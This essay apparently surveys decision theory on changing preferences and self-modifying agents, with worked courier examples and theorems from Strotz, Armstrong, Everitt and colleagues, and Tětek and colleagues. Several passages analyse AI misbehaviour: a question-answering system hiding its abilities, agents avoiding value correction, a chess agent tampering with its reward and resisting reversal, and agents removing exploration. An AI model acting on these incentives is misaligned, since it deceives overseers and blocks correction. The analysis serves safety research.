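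He describes three ways of dealing with the conflict. Suppose Anna decides in the evening whether to hire the bicycle for the next day, at a nonrefundable cost of 1.

- A *naive* chooser (Strotz's "spendthrift") doesn't foresee the change. She hires the bicycle, expecting 6.8 − 1 = 5.8, then leaves it unused and ends up with 4.0.
- A *sophisticated* chooser picks the best plan among those she will actually carry out. She knows that she won't cycle, so she saves the fee and gets 5.0. Strotz calls this consistent planning.
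- A *committed* chooser hires the bicycle and pays a colleague, say, 0.3 to lock the van away on "dry" mornings. She gets 5.5.

Foresight without a way to commit therefore helps somewhat, but it doesn't restore the original plan. It also doesn't always make people more prudent. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated savers behave identically under logarithmic utility. With other utility functions, sophisticated savers may save more or less than naive ones.

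Strotz thought commitment was common. He had his own university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. He notes that anyone who binds herself should expect to resent it later, since otherwise the binding would have had no purpose. He was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often, and his explanation is that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open. Anna's lock would also take away an option she might need, since it would keep her out of the van on a "dry" morning when she had a piano to deliver.

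Strotz also describes two possible results of teaching a child thrift. The training may change the child's tastes, and so the utility function, in which case the conflict disappears and the adult has no use for commitment. Or it may only drill the child to behave consistently while the old tastes remain. The adult will then binge occasionally and will still accept a binding commitment when one is available.

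### Wanting a different self or a different forecast

Beth behaves exactly like Anna on every ordinary morning, but she has always had a single utility function, defined over pairs of an observation and an outcome. After "rain" it agrees with $u$. After "dry" it gives 1 to the van and 0 to the bicycle, whatever the actual weather. Anna sees the change as a corruption of what she wants, whereas Beth sees the van as what is worth having on a "dry" morning.

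If Beth leaves the forecast alone, her expected utility is 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.3. Locking the van away on "dry" mornings would reduce this to 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.8, so she has no reason to use a lock, a drill or a rewritten utility function. But if she could bribe the forecaster to say "rain" every day, the van and the bicycle would each give her 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.0. She would give up as much as 1.7 in expected utility to do this, even though it would destroy her only source of information.

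| Arrangement | Value to Anna | Value to Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Lock the van away on "dry" | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Make the forecast always "rain" | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Anna wants to change what she will do at an observation, whereas Beth wants to change which observation she makes. But an agent who tampers with the forecast isn't necessarily like Beth. If Anna were going to spend "dry" mornings in bed, which $u$ values at 0, her expected utility would be only 2.8, and she would also bribe the forecaster if she had no lock. If the lock and the bribe cost the same, she would choose the lock.

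The scale of Beth's utilities and any constant added to them don't affect her choice after the forecast, but they determine whether she tampers with the forecast and in which direction. Multiplying her "dry" utilities by ten makes the van worth 10 and leaves the bicycle at 0. Her morning choices stay the same, but leaving things alone is now worth 7.8 and a forecast of "dry" every day would be worth 10, so she would bribe the forecaster to say "dry" instead. If 3.4 is added to the original "dry" utilities, leaving things alone is worth 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 5.0, which removes her reason to tamper. Some designs for agents that accept correction deliberately add a similar compensating term, for instance to an agent whose goal switches when somebody presses a shutdown button.

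Writing down a utility function for each observation does not determine whether the agent will resemble Anna or Beth. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* calls a rule that takes an input, such as an observation, and returns a utility function a *conditional utility function*. Such a rule is often mathematically the same as a single utility function over observations and outcomes together. Anna and Beth differ in how they evaluate mornings other than the present one. Anna applies tonight's function to all of them, while Beth evaluates each morning with that morning's own function.

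The same post gives an example of Beth's motive in a system that answers questions. If the system scores better on easy questions, and people ask harder ones of systems that seem capable, it has an incentive to hide its abilities. The post tentatively suggests an agent that treats the observation it conditions on as certain, as if it could not have been otherwise. Such an agent would see no gain in influencing its inputs. The post leaves open how to make an agent reason that way when its conduct does affect what it observes.

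### Learning what to value

Both motives appear in agents that are supposed to learn their values from people. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates them with a problem called "Cake or Death". An agent assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that cakes are valuable and that deaths are. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which hypothesis is correct before acting.

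Suppose first that the agent judges its later actions by its present, evenly divided values. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, each worth 0.5 to it, for a total of 1.5. If it asks, half the time it will bake a cake, which it now values at only 0.5, and half the time it will cause three deaths. The average is 1.0, so it avoids asking. Like Anna, the agent thinks its corrected self will act on the wrong values.

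Armstrong's repair evaluates each possible world $w$ by the values that are probably correct in that world, $\sum_u P(C(u)\mid w)\,u(w)$, where $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0, and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent asks. But if the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", it prefers not to hear it. Asking then yields one cake, worth 1, while not asking still yields 1.5, because the agent's values stay divided until someone answers. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, it would have the same motive as Beth and would sacrifice some utility to get the answer.

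Asking predictably moves the agent's values in one direction. To prevent this, Armstrong requires that, whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign later to a given utility function being correct equal the probability it assigns now. He calls this conservation of expected ethics and compares it with the principle of Reflection for beliefs. An agent that satisfies this condition can still learn a great deal, but it can't expect its values to shift towards cake.

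Even this turns out to be too weak. Let the agent know that it can make three of one thing and one of the other, without yet knowing which is which, and let it find out before it acts. It expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source were to tell it that the harder option is the right one, it would make one of those and get 1, so it will try not to hear this. Yet the news leaves cake and death equally probable, and so doesn't violate the requirement. Armstrong strengthens the condition to hold given any fact $h$ and any action $a$:

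$$E\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h).$$

He admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies this, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

Suppose that on some days cleanliness really is all that matters, and that an honest forecast of "dry" reveals which days those are without making them so. If Beth bribes the forecaster and takes the van every morning, cleanliness is still all that matters on only half the days, so she gets 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.3, the same as without the bribe. An agent has no reason to forge evidence about its values if it thinks they are fixed by something the forgery doesn't affect.

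### Good for whoever I turn out to be

Ordinary self-interest can also change with the observation. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory (the rule of choosing by the value an option had before the observation, even after observing), gives an example in the comments on his post *Where do selfish values come from?* An egoist is about to enter a copying machine. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other.

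Before the copying, she thinks she is equally likely to find herself as either copy. If the chooser takes the single unit, she expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the chooser gives the other copy two units, she expects 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so she wants the chooser to be generous. But a chooser who is still an egoist compares 1 for itself with 0 and takes the single unit. She therefore has a reason to alter herself before she is copied.

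The phrase "my pleasure" refers to something different after the observation. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the pleasures of the two copies, she maximises $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ beforehand. Afterwards one copy maximises $x_1$ and the other $x_2$, and neither of these functions equals the earlier one up to scale and an additive constant. She could also be described as having a single function over pairs of "who I am" and "what happens", which makes her look like Beth. She still wants to bind herself, because a choice made on finding that she is one copy affects the payoff on finding that she is the other. The proof that acting on each observation gives the best policy assumed no such influence.

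One commenter objected that a self-interested agent doesn't need a detailed description of itself, because it can just point to itself. He compared this to a file position stored in a computer's memory, which picks out the right data as long as it stays on that machine. The comparison also explains why copying the agent causes trouble, since each copy inherits the same pointer but the pointer refers to a different person in each copy.

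Wei Dai considers three designs for a selfish agent. The first agent's utility depends only on its own perceptions. The second has a fixed utility function over the whole world, with a detailed description of one individual written into it. The third starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Only the second is reflectively stable, and people can't work that way, since nobody is born with such a description in the brain. The instability therefore comes from defining the individual the agent cares about as "me", since selfishness towards a named individual is as stable as any other goal.

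An agent whose concern narrows as it observes could stop the process by freezing its present values. If it does so before it is copied, it will go on caring about both copies, but if it waits until afterwards, each copy will freeze its concern for itself and the conflict will become permanent. Wei Dai suggests that a person might instead regard the earlier narrowing as a mistake and rewind it, but someone who rewinds to before her first observation is no longer selfish at all. Dai doesn't say which course is right, and in 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he still listed the instability of such values as an open problem. Updateless decision theory avoids this instability only by assuming that the agent's utility function contains no "me" or "now".

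A reply to that post compares the copies to the successive selves of someone who discounts the future unevenly. In both cases, versions of one agent disagree, across space or time, and the reply argues that a rational agent should settle the disagreement by internal negotiation. That is plausible before the copying, when there is one agent and a generous policy is worth twice as much to it. It is less clear what would motivate a copy that already knows it is the chooser, unless an earlier agreement binds it or it still cares about the other copy. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* accordingly asks whether planning and acting should agree for an agent whose "uncentred" desires stay the same, meaning desires about what the world is like rather than who or when the agent is within it.

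### Changes an agent welcomes

People don't always want to prevent a change in their values. Someone may look forward to caring about different things when she is older, and would think it absurd to stop her older self from acting on those new values. Anna's reason for binding herself depends on $u$ giving no weight to what she will want in the morning.

Suppose Anna's present utility function does give weight to this, adding a credit $c$ on any morning when she gets the vehicle she then prefers. Tonight she values the van after "dry" at $4.4+c$ and the bicycle at 8.0. With a credit of 2, the lock is worth 0.5 × (8.0 − 6.4) = 0.8 to her instead of 1.8. If the credit is 3.6 or more, she doesn't want the lock. She still evaluates the change by her present utility function, but that function now takes her later tastes into account. The credit also breaks the fairness assumption, since a courier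 who takes the van gladly gets more than one who takes it because of a drill.

Expected utility theory doesn't settle whether she ought to give such a credit. Weirich, in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, argues that the rule to maximise expected utility is insufficient when carrying out an option changes the desires by which one evaluates it. L. A. Paul presses a similar point about experiences that change what a person values. As *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) puts her challenge, if decision theory is supposed to explain how we justify our choices, how does someone determine the value of an act that leads to such an experience? Evaluating a whole life at once doesn't help. As *Aggregating utility across time* explains, the utility of a sequence of stages measures the agent's preference for that sequence over others, and if preferences change along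 the way, one still has to say whose preference is meant.

Strotz thought the problem was the same as comparing the interests of different people. He imagined brothers who share an estate. The eldest divides each year's income according to how much he cares about each brother, but every year the eldest dies and the next takes over with his own favourites. The eldest could set up an irrevocable trust or give more to his favourites while he still can. Strotz saw no neutral way to decide which brother's wishes should govern the estate.

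An agent has a better reason to welcome a change in its preferences if it expects its later self to know more. Someone who expects to be wiser about music in ten years can defer to her future taste as the courier defers to an honest forecast, treating her present preference as an estimate and the change as a correction. The prospect that her later self will be satisfied is a weaker reason. If Anna counts it in her later self's favour that she gets what she wants, whatever that is, then she also has a reason to acquire wants that are easy to satisfy, like the agent that would rather not hear that cake is right when deaths are easier to produce.

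## How an agent evaluates its modified self

Anna and Beth could change their later choices only by indirect means, such as a lock or a bribe. A program might be able to write its next utility function as easily as it takes any other action. Whether it would keep its current function depends on which quantity it maximises, and Everitt and colleagues compare three candidates. All three are equivalent to ordinary expected utility for an agent that can't modify itself, so a designer who never considered self-modification could write down any of them without noticing the difference.

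### Actions that name a successor

In their model, the agent and its environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent acts, and the environment answers with a percept, such as a sensor reading. The agent's observation is the whole history of earlier actions and percepts. Every action has two parts,

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\pi_{t+1}),$$

where $\check a_t$ is what the agent does in the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that names the policy it is already running leaves itself unchanged. In the utility version of the model, $u_{t+1}$ takes the place of $\pi_{t+1}$. Either way, the original policy chooses only the first action. What happens later depends on what each policy installs.

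The agent picks its next policy by name, and the name might be a computer program. A policy specifies which policy to install after each possible history, so there are always more policies than names, and some policies must be unnamed. This does not affect the results, because one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts future utility by a constant factor $\gamma$ per step, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. The most it can expect from any point onwards is therefore $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$.

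The model makes self-modification easier than it would be in reality, since the agent can install anything it can name at any step. It also assumes that utilities and percepts depend on what the agent does in the world and not on its modifications as such, which is a form of fairness. A designer could drop the second assumption by adding a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. But the penalty would need exceptions for useful rewrites, such as those that only speed up a calculation, and Everitt and colleagues think the exceptions would be hard to specify.

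### Three ways to score the future

Let $h_k$ be the history up to and including step $k$, leaving out the modifications. At step $t$, the three agents maximise the following quantities:

- Hedonistic: $E_{\text{ig}}\big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\big]$
- Ignorant: $E_{\text{ig}}\big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\big]$
- Realistic: $E_{\text{re}}\big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\big]$

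They differ in the expectation and in the utility function. $E_{\text{ig}}$ assumes that the policy under evaluation will keep choosing every action, whatever the agent installs. $E_{\text{re}}$ assumes, correctly, that each action will come from the policy installed by then. The agent's current utility function is $u_t$, while $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have chosen by the end of step $k$.

Suppose a robot courier faces two days of certain rain. Its present utility function $u$, which has a maximum of 10, gives the van 6 each day and the bicycle 0. The robot doesn't discount the second day. On the first morning it takes the van and chooses whether to keep $u$ for good or replace it with a "contented" function that gives 10 to everything. A contented robot has no preference between the vehicles, so suppose it takes the bicycle, which is nearer the door. The table gives the value of each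 option to the three agents, and to a variant of the hedonistic agent that does foresee what it will do.

| Agent | What it expects on day two if it switches | Function it scores with | Value of keeping $u$ | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | van | future | 12 | 20 |
| Hedonistic, with foresight | bicycle | future | 12 | 20 |
| Ignorant | van | present | 12 | 12 |
| Realistic | bicycle | present | 12 | 6 |

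Both hedonistic robots switch utility functions, the ignorant one may switch or keep $u$, and the realistic one keeps $u$. Any robot that switches gets only 6 as measured by its original utility function.

Beth resembles the hedonistic agent, except that she can only change her future scoring function through the forecaster. Anna resembles the realistic agent, and Strotz's naive chooser makes the same mistake as the ignorant agent.

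### What the three agents do

For the hedonistic agent, let $u'$ be a function that gives the highest utility to everything. Everitt and colleagues prove in their Theorem 14 that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that installs $u'$ at every step. With $u'$ in place, each term of the sum is 1 whatever the agent does, so foresight doesn't help, and the total is the maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

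Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. A hedonistic agent submits the command and then has no reason to play well. It might still have a reason to stop anyone from changing the function back, and in the worst case it would care only about its own survival. Or it might be indifferent to being shut down. They don't work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

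By Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in which successor they install after some history have the same ignorant value, provided the successors don't depend on past modifications. The agent computes this value by assuming that its present policy will choose all later actions, so the choice of successor doesn't affect the result. An ignorant agent therefore has no motive to seek or avoid self-modification, and may modify itself by accident. In this model, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has installed a new policy. Agents designed as if their actions could never affect their own workings are typically ignorant. But an agent with an accurate model of its own hardware can still maximise ignorant value, so better knowledge doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

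The realistic agent is the subject of Theorem 16. Let $Q_1(h,a)$ be the realistic value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, scored by the original function $u_1$. If the original policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by this standard, then for every step $t$ and every history $h$ that the agent actually reaches,

$$Q_1\big(h,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q_1\big(h,\pi_1(h)\big).$$

Whatever policy is running by step $t$, its choice is as good as the one the original policy would have made.

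The proof is by induction on the time step. Suppose every policy has chosen optimally up to step $t$, and the policy running at step $t$ installs a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. The successor does strictly worse than $\pi_1$ after that percept and no better after any other. Since the agent assigns every percept positive probability, installing $\pi_1$ would have had a higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption that the policy at step $t$ chose optimally. This is the same argument as the earlier one using the sum over observations, applied to the choice of the next policy instead of the next action.

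The theorem allows harmless modifications. If the contented robot would have taken the van anyway, the realistic robot would value switching at 12 and might switch. An installed policy may also contain terrible responses to histories that can no longer occur. Everitt and colleagues therefore call optimal policies "essentially" non-modifying.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent both foresees the consequences and judges them by its present utility function. The four rows of the table cover all combinations of these two features, and only the realistic agent has both. Omohundro's informal argument that an agent will guard its goals therefore holds only for agents with both features. Such agents must also know which of their actions would modify them, and how. Everitt and colleagues assume this knowledge but would like agents to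 learn it instead.

A realistic chess agent won't replace its utility function, but it might hack the chess program to make it report a win. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the function stays the same and only its input changes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input as separate problems that need separate solutions.

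If $u_1$ contains an error, a realistic agent will also resist having it corrected. If the designers make the agent occasionally try actions that seem inferior, so that it can correct mistaken beliefs about the world, the agent may remove that behavior because each such trial lowers its expected utility.

### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, used a similar model, in which a policy maps each history to an action and the policy to use next. His agent is realistic, meaning that it evaluates successors by what they would do, using its present utility function. It picks the pair of action and successor with the highest value. If several pairs tie for best, it chooses one that keeps the current policy, if there is one, because Hibbard sees no point in self-modification without improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also requires a strict gain.

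Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that this agent never modifies itself if it discounts at a constant rate and the environment can neither read nor alter its program. The agent would switch only if the new policy were strictly better than the old one after at least one possible observation. But the old policy already selects the best available pair after every observation, so no new policy can be strictly better.

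This result depends heavily on the tie rule. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement also holds for ignorant agents. The robot courier is an example. The ignorant robot values both options at 12, so a rule against switching without a gain keeps it as it is. Now suppose it passes a free charging point worth 0.1 to it, and plugging in also installs the contented function. The ignorant robot expects 12.1 and plugs in, although it will end up with 6.1 by its present function. The realistic robot foresees the 6.1 and drives on. Theorem 16 holds without a tie rule, because a realistic agent loses nothing however it breaks ties.

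Hibbard argues that Proposition 4 doesn't prevent an agent from improving its own predictions. He says an agent can't evaluate a better model of the world by looking ahead with its present one. It finds the better model by looking back over its history, and the definition of the agent already includes this learning. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he adds that the definition may also include changes to the agent's utility function. His example is Daniel Dewey's proposed agent, which weights a pool of possible utility functions by their probability given what it has observed. The weighted pool is equivalent to a single, fixed utility function over histories.

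The equivalence matters because Everitt and colleagues warn that some realistic agents will want to stop learning what to value. If learning replaces $u_1$ with a different function, an agent has Anna's motive to prevent it. If the whole learning process is part of one fixed function, the agent has at most Beth's motive to influence what it observes.

### Agents that choose almost the best action

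Theorem 16 assumes that the original policy is exactly optimal, which is unlikely for any agent in a complicated world. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the loss from self-modification is not guaranteed to be small, even for a nearly optimal agent.

They use the same model, and their agents foresee the effects of self-modification and judge them by their present utility function. But they need only come close to the best. An agent with policy $\pi$ is an *ε-optimiser* at history $h$ if

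$$Q\big(h,\pi(h)\big)\;\ge\;\sup_{\pi'}Q\big(h,\pi'(h)\big)-\varepsilon.$$

In other words, its choice is worth at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best available choice. The courier who accepted any arrangement worth at least 4.5, when the best was worth 6.8, fits this definition with $\varepsilon=2.3$.

Their Theorem 7 takes an agent that is an ε-optimiser at the start, before anything has happened. By step $t$ it may have rewritten itself many times. The expected loss from that point on, compared with putting the original policy back in charge, is at most

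$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The proof uses discounting, which makes a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ count as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. The agent's loss, valued at the start, is at most $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ can be at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. It also can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most the agent can gain. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, the limit on $\delta$ grows exponentially with $t$ until it reaches $1/(1-\gamma)$.

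Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, so that the most an agent can get is 10, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$, or 1% of that. The expected loss can be as high as 0.1 at step 1, 0.29 at step 11, 0.82 at step 21, 2.4 at step 31, 6.8 at step 41 and the full 10 at step 45.

Some agents come close to this limit. Tětek and colleagues describe one that can either work, for a utility of 1 per step, or idle, for 0. It follows a series of policies, each of which installs the next. With the numbers above, the first 44 policies work and all the later ones idle. Judged from the first step, idling forever from step 45 loses only $0.9^{44}\times 10\approx 0.097$ of utility, which is within the agent's margin of 0.1, but by step 45 the agent loses all the utility it could still have gained.

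### The part played by discounting

Less patient agents can deteriorate faster. If the margin stays at 1% of the attainable value, the discount factor determines the earliest step at which the agent could lose everything:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Highest attainable value | Margin $\varepsilon$ | First step at which the bound allows total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 45 |
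| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 460 |

Greater precision helps little. At $\gamma=0.9$, making an agent's margin a hundred times smaller only roughly doubles the time before it could lose everything, to 89 steps.

Whether such a loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. If people care only about discounted utility, there is no problem, since the agent loses at most $\varepsilon$ of it. But designers may add a discount factor only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. In that case, the people at step 45 will have an agent that has stopped working, even though the loss looked small at the start. An undiscounted task with a fixed number of steps would avoid this growth. A loss of $\delta$ would count as $\delta$ from the beginning, so the same argument would limit it to $\varepsilon$ at every step. Tětek and colleagues list this case among those still to be analysed.

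Strotz's condition for keeping to a plan, discounting at a constant rate, is not enough for an agent with a margin for error. The agent's earlier and later selves rank plans the same way, but a mistake that is negligible to the earlier self can be catastrophic to the later one.

### What rewriting adds

A policy that never changes could also include an instruction to idle from step 45 and still be an ε-optimiser at the start, just as the series of policies is. The comparison with agents that can't rewrite themselves therefore depends on assuming that those agents remain ε-optimisers at every later history. This is reasonable if the same imperfect procedure makes a new choice at each step. At step 45 that procedure would compare working with idling, find a difference of 10, and choose working. An agent that can rewrite itself may have discarded the procedure by then.

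The loss would therefore stay below $\varepsilon$ if every successor were an ε-optimiser when it acted. The theorem requires only that the first agent be an ε-optimiser at the first step.

Tětek and colleagues find that other imperfections don't have this effect. If an agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge, its worst-case loss is the same with self-modification as without it. An agent whose utility function is off by at most $\varepsilon$ per step loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, with the factor of 2 because it may both overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.2. If instead the agent's probabilities for the next percept are off by at most 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. An agent that discounts too steeply also has a fixed limit on its loss. In all these cases Theorem 16 applies from the agent's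 own point of view, so the agent never installs a successor that is worse by its mistaken standards. It therefore keeps its mistake but doesn't add to it.

If an agent has several imperfections, the limits for each one add up. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly from imperfect choice but loses more from a wrong utility function, so designers can sometimes improve the combined guarantee by adjusting the discount rate.

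When $\varepsilon=0$, Theorem 7 reduces to a slightly weaker form of Everitt and colleagues' result, in which the later policies are as good as the original one with probability 1 ("almost surely"). Tětek and colleagues say the stronger form has counterexamples. These would have to involve percepts of probability zero, which Everitt and colleagues exclude by assumption.

### Worst cases and typical agents

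Theorem 7 shows that knowing an agent's margin of error at the start isn't enough to guarantee its later performance. It doesn't show that imperfect agents usually deteriorate. The agent that idles from step 45 was constructed to prove that the bound is nearly exact, and nothing in the theorem suggests that an agent whose mistakes came from, say, limited computing time would choose the same series of policies. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do so badly, but they study the worst case because it determines whether a formal guarantee is possible.

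The bound can also be too reassuring about a single run, since it concerns an average. Suppose that the first percept is a warning light with a probability of 1%, and that the agent installs a successor which works normally if the light stays off but idles for ever if it comes on. With $\gamma=0.9$, this costs it 9 in the unlucky case and 0.09 on average, which is within a margin of 0.1. One such agent in a hundred is useless from the second step. (This corrects an example in the paper, which as printed has the two percepts the wrong way round.)

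For mistaken knowledge, Tětek and colleagues study random errors as well as the worst case. When the error in the utility function is random at each step, the expected loss in an environment they construct is still a quarter of the worst-case limit. For random errors in belief, it is at least a sixteenth. They have no comparable result for imperfect choice, where losses can grow exponentially. They expect the analysis to be very different if large errors are possible but rare.

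Tětek and colleagues suggest that it might help an agent to know that it was error-prone, because it would then hesitate to rewrite itself. But they doubt that this would help in their model, where any reasoning about the margin is subject to the same margin. They also leave out human operators, who could correct the agent and might notice at step 45 that it had stopped working.

Later work describes other ways a series of attractive modifications can end badly. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses how a modification that raises an agent's expected performance may also damage its ability to learn from later feedback, including correction. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the agent's score on a bounded test but lowers its true score. A guarantee for each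 update that is based on the test therefore need not protect the agent over many updates.

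## Whether a stable agent must maximise expected utility

Most of the results so far concern whether an agent that maximises expected utility would keep its way of choosing. The reverse question is whether an agent must maximise expected utility if it always appoints a successor that behaves as it would itself.

### An agent that appoints its opposite

Suppose an agent chooses $1 million for sure over a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but chooses a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Many people choose this way in a closely related pair of problems that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

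No utility function yields both choices. Let receiving nothing have utility 0, $5 million have utility 1 and $1 million have utility $v$. The first choice requires $v>10/11$, but the second requires $0.10>0.11v$, which means $v<10/11$.

Now the agent has to appoint a successor. With probability 11% the successor will face the choice between the sure million and the gamble, and otherwise it will get nothing. Appointing a successor that would take the million gives an 11% chance of $1 million, while appointing one that would gamble gives a 10% chance of $5 million. The agent prefers the 10% chance of $5 million, so it appoints the successor that would gamble, even though the agent would take the sure million itself.

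The conflict can also be in the opposite direction. Siniscalchi describes an agent that gets $1 million unless an event with probability 11% occurs, in which case it must choose between $1 million and the gamble. Beforehand it wants to be sure of the million, but once the event has occurred it prefers the gamble, so it would appoint a successor more cautious than itself.

### The theorem

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves that every agent of a certain kind either maximises expected utility or has a problem like this somewhere. These agents face *scenarios*. A scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action the agent could take, and a lottery is a probability distribution over a fixed, finite set of outcomes. Every scenario has the same number of actions, at least two, and the agent may randomise between them.

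The theorem has two axioms:

- *Consequentialism.* The agent's choice depends only on the list of lotteries. This is a weak condition (and has little to do with the ethical doctrine of the same name). An agent that always takes the first action satisfies it, and so does one that assigns numbers to outcomes and picks the action whose expected number is closest to 12.
- *Reflective stability.* A leader has to appoint a successor without knowing which scenario the successor will face, though it knows the probability of each. Suppose at least one candidate would produce the same lottery over outcomes as the leader in every scenario. Then the leader's choice must lead to the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate.

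Choosing whom to appoint is itself a scenario. Each candidate is equivalent to a lottery over outcomes, and the leader can base the choice only on those lotteries.

A consequentialist agent is reflectively stable for any number of scenarios if and only if it maximises expected utility. The better-known theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) reaches a similar conclusion from four axioms about preferences, the most disputed of which is *independence*. Independence requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer some chance of A and otherwise C to the same chance of B and otherwise C. The Allais agent violates this when the chance is 11% and C is "nothing". The usual defence of independence is that agents who violate it will pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started, but this assumes that the agent minds losing money. The succession theorem doesn't assume this,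 or even that the agent has preferences, since both its axioms concern only what the agent does.

### The proof

With three possible outcomes, we can draw lotteries as points in a triangle, where a mixture of two lotteries lies on the line between them. A direction is *free* for an agent in a scenario if another available lottery lies in that direction from the one the agent chose.

When the Allais agent takes the sure million, switching to the option it declined would change the probabilities of $1 million, $5 million and nothing by −1, +10/11 and +1/11. When it takes the 10% chance of $5 million, switching would change them by +0.11, −0.10 and −0.01. The second set of changes is the first multiplied by −0.11, so the agent has two opposed free directions. The first step of the proof is to show that a stable agent never has two opposed free directions.

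Suppose the leader chooses lottery $L_1$ in scenario 1 and $L_2$ in scenario 2, but could also have chosen $L_1+d$ in scenario 1 and $L_2-d$ in scenario 2, where $d$ is some change in the probabilities. In each of two possible appointments, A and B, the successor faces scenario 1 with probability one half. Otherwise, it faces scenario 2 in appointment A, and a scenario in which every action gives $L_2-d$ in appointment B.

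| Appointment | Candidate | In scenario 1 | Otherwise | Overall lottery | Acts like the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $(L_1+L_2)/2$ | yes |
| A | second | $L_1$ | $L_2-d$ | $(L_1+L_2-d)/2$ | no |
| B | first | $L_1+d$ | $L_2-d$ | $(L_1+L_2)/2$ | no |
| B | second | $L_1$ | $L_2-d$ | $(L_1+L_2-d)/2$ | yes |

The leader sees the same two lotteries in the same order both times, so by consequentialism it must choose the same one. But stability requires it to choose the first lottery in A and the second in B, and these differ unless $d$ is zero. Any further candidates can offer the same lotteries in both appointments, so adding them doesn't remove the conflict.

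Scenarios 1 and 2 can be the same scenario, so a stable agent never chooses a lottery strictly between two others it could have had. It therefore never randomises between actions that lead to different lotteries.

Suppose the leader declines to add $d_1$ in scenario 1 and $d_2$ in scenario 2. Suppose also that the successor will face scenario 1 with probability $p$ and scenario 2 otherwise, and that one candidate would make both moves. Appointing that candidate instead of one like the leader would change the overall lottery by $p\,d_1+(1-p)\,d_2$. The leader declines this change too, so the set of declined moves is *convex*, meaning that any mixture of declined moves is also a declined move.

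The set of reversed moves is also convex, and by the first step the two sets don't overlap. The *hyperplane separation theorem* says that a flat surface can then be placed between them. Both sets contain arbitrarily small moves, so the surface passes through zero. Let $u$ be an arrow perpendicular to it, pointing away from the declined moves. No declined move would have increased

$$u\cdot L=\sum_i p_i\,u_i,$$

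where $p_i$ is the probability that lottery $L$ gives to outcome $i$. This is an expected utility, with the components of $u$ as the utilities, and the agent has maximised it. The arrow's direction is unique. If two directions fitted all the agent's choices, we could construct a scenario in which they required different ones.

Some declined moves may lie in the surface, meaning the agent chose between lotteries of equal expected utility. Repeating the argument inside the surface yields a second utility function that breaks these ties, then a third if necessary, and so on. In the theorem, "expected-utility maximiser" therefore includes a courier who first minimises the probability of an accident and considers her earnings only when two routes are equally safe. She would not accept even a slightly higher risk for any amount of money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom excludes such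 agents.

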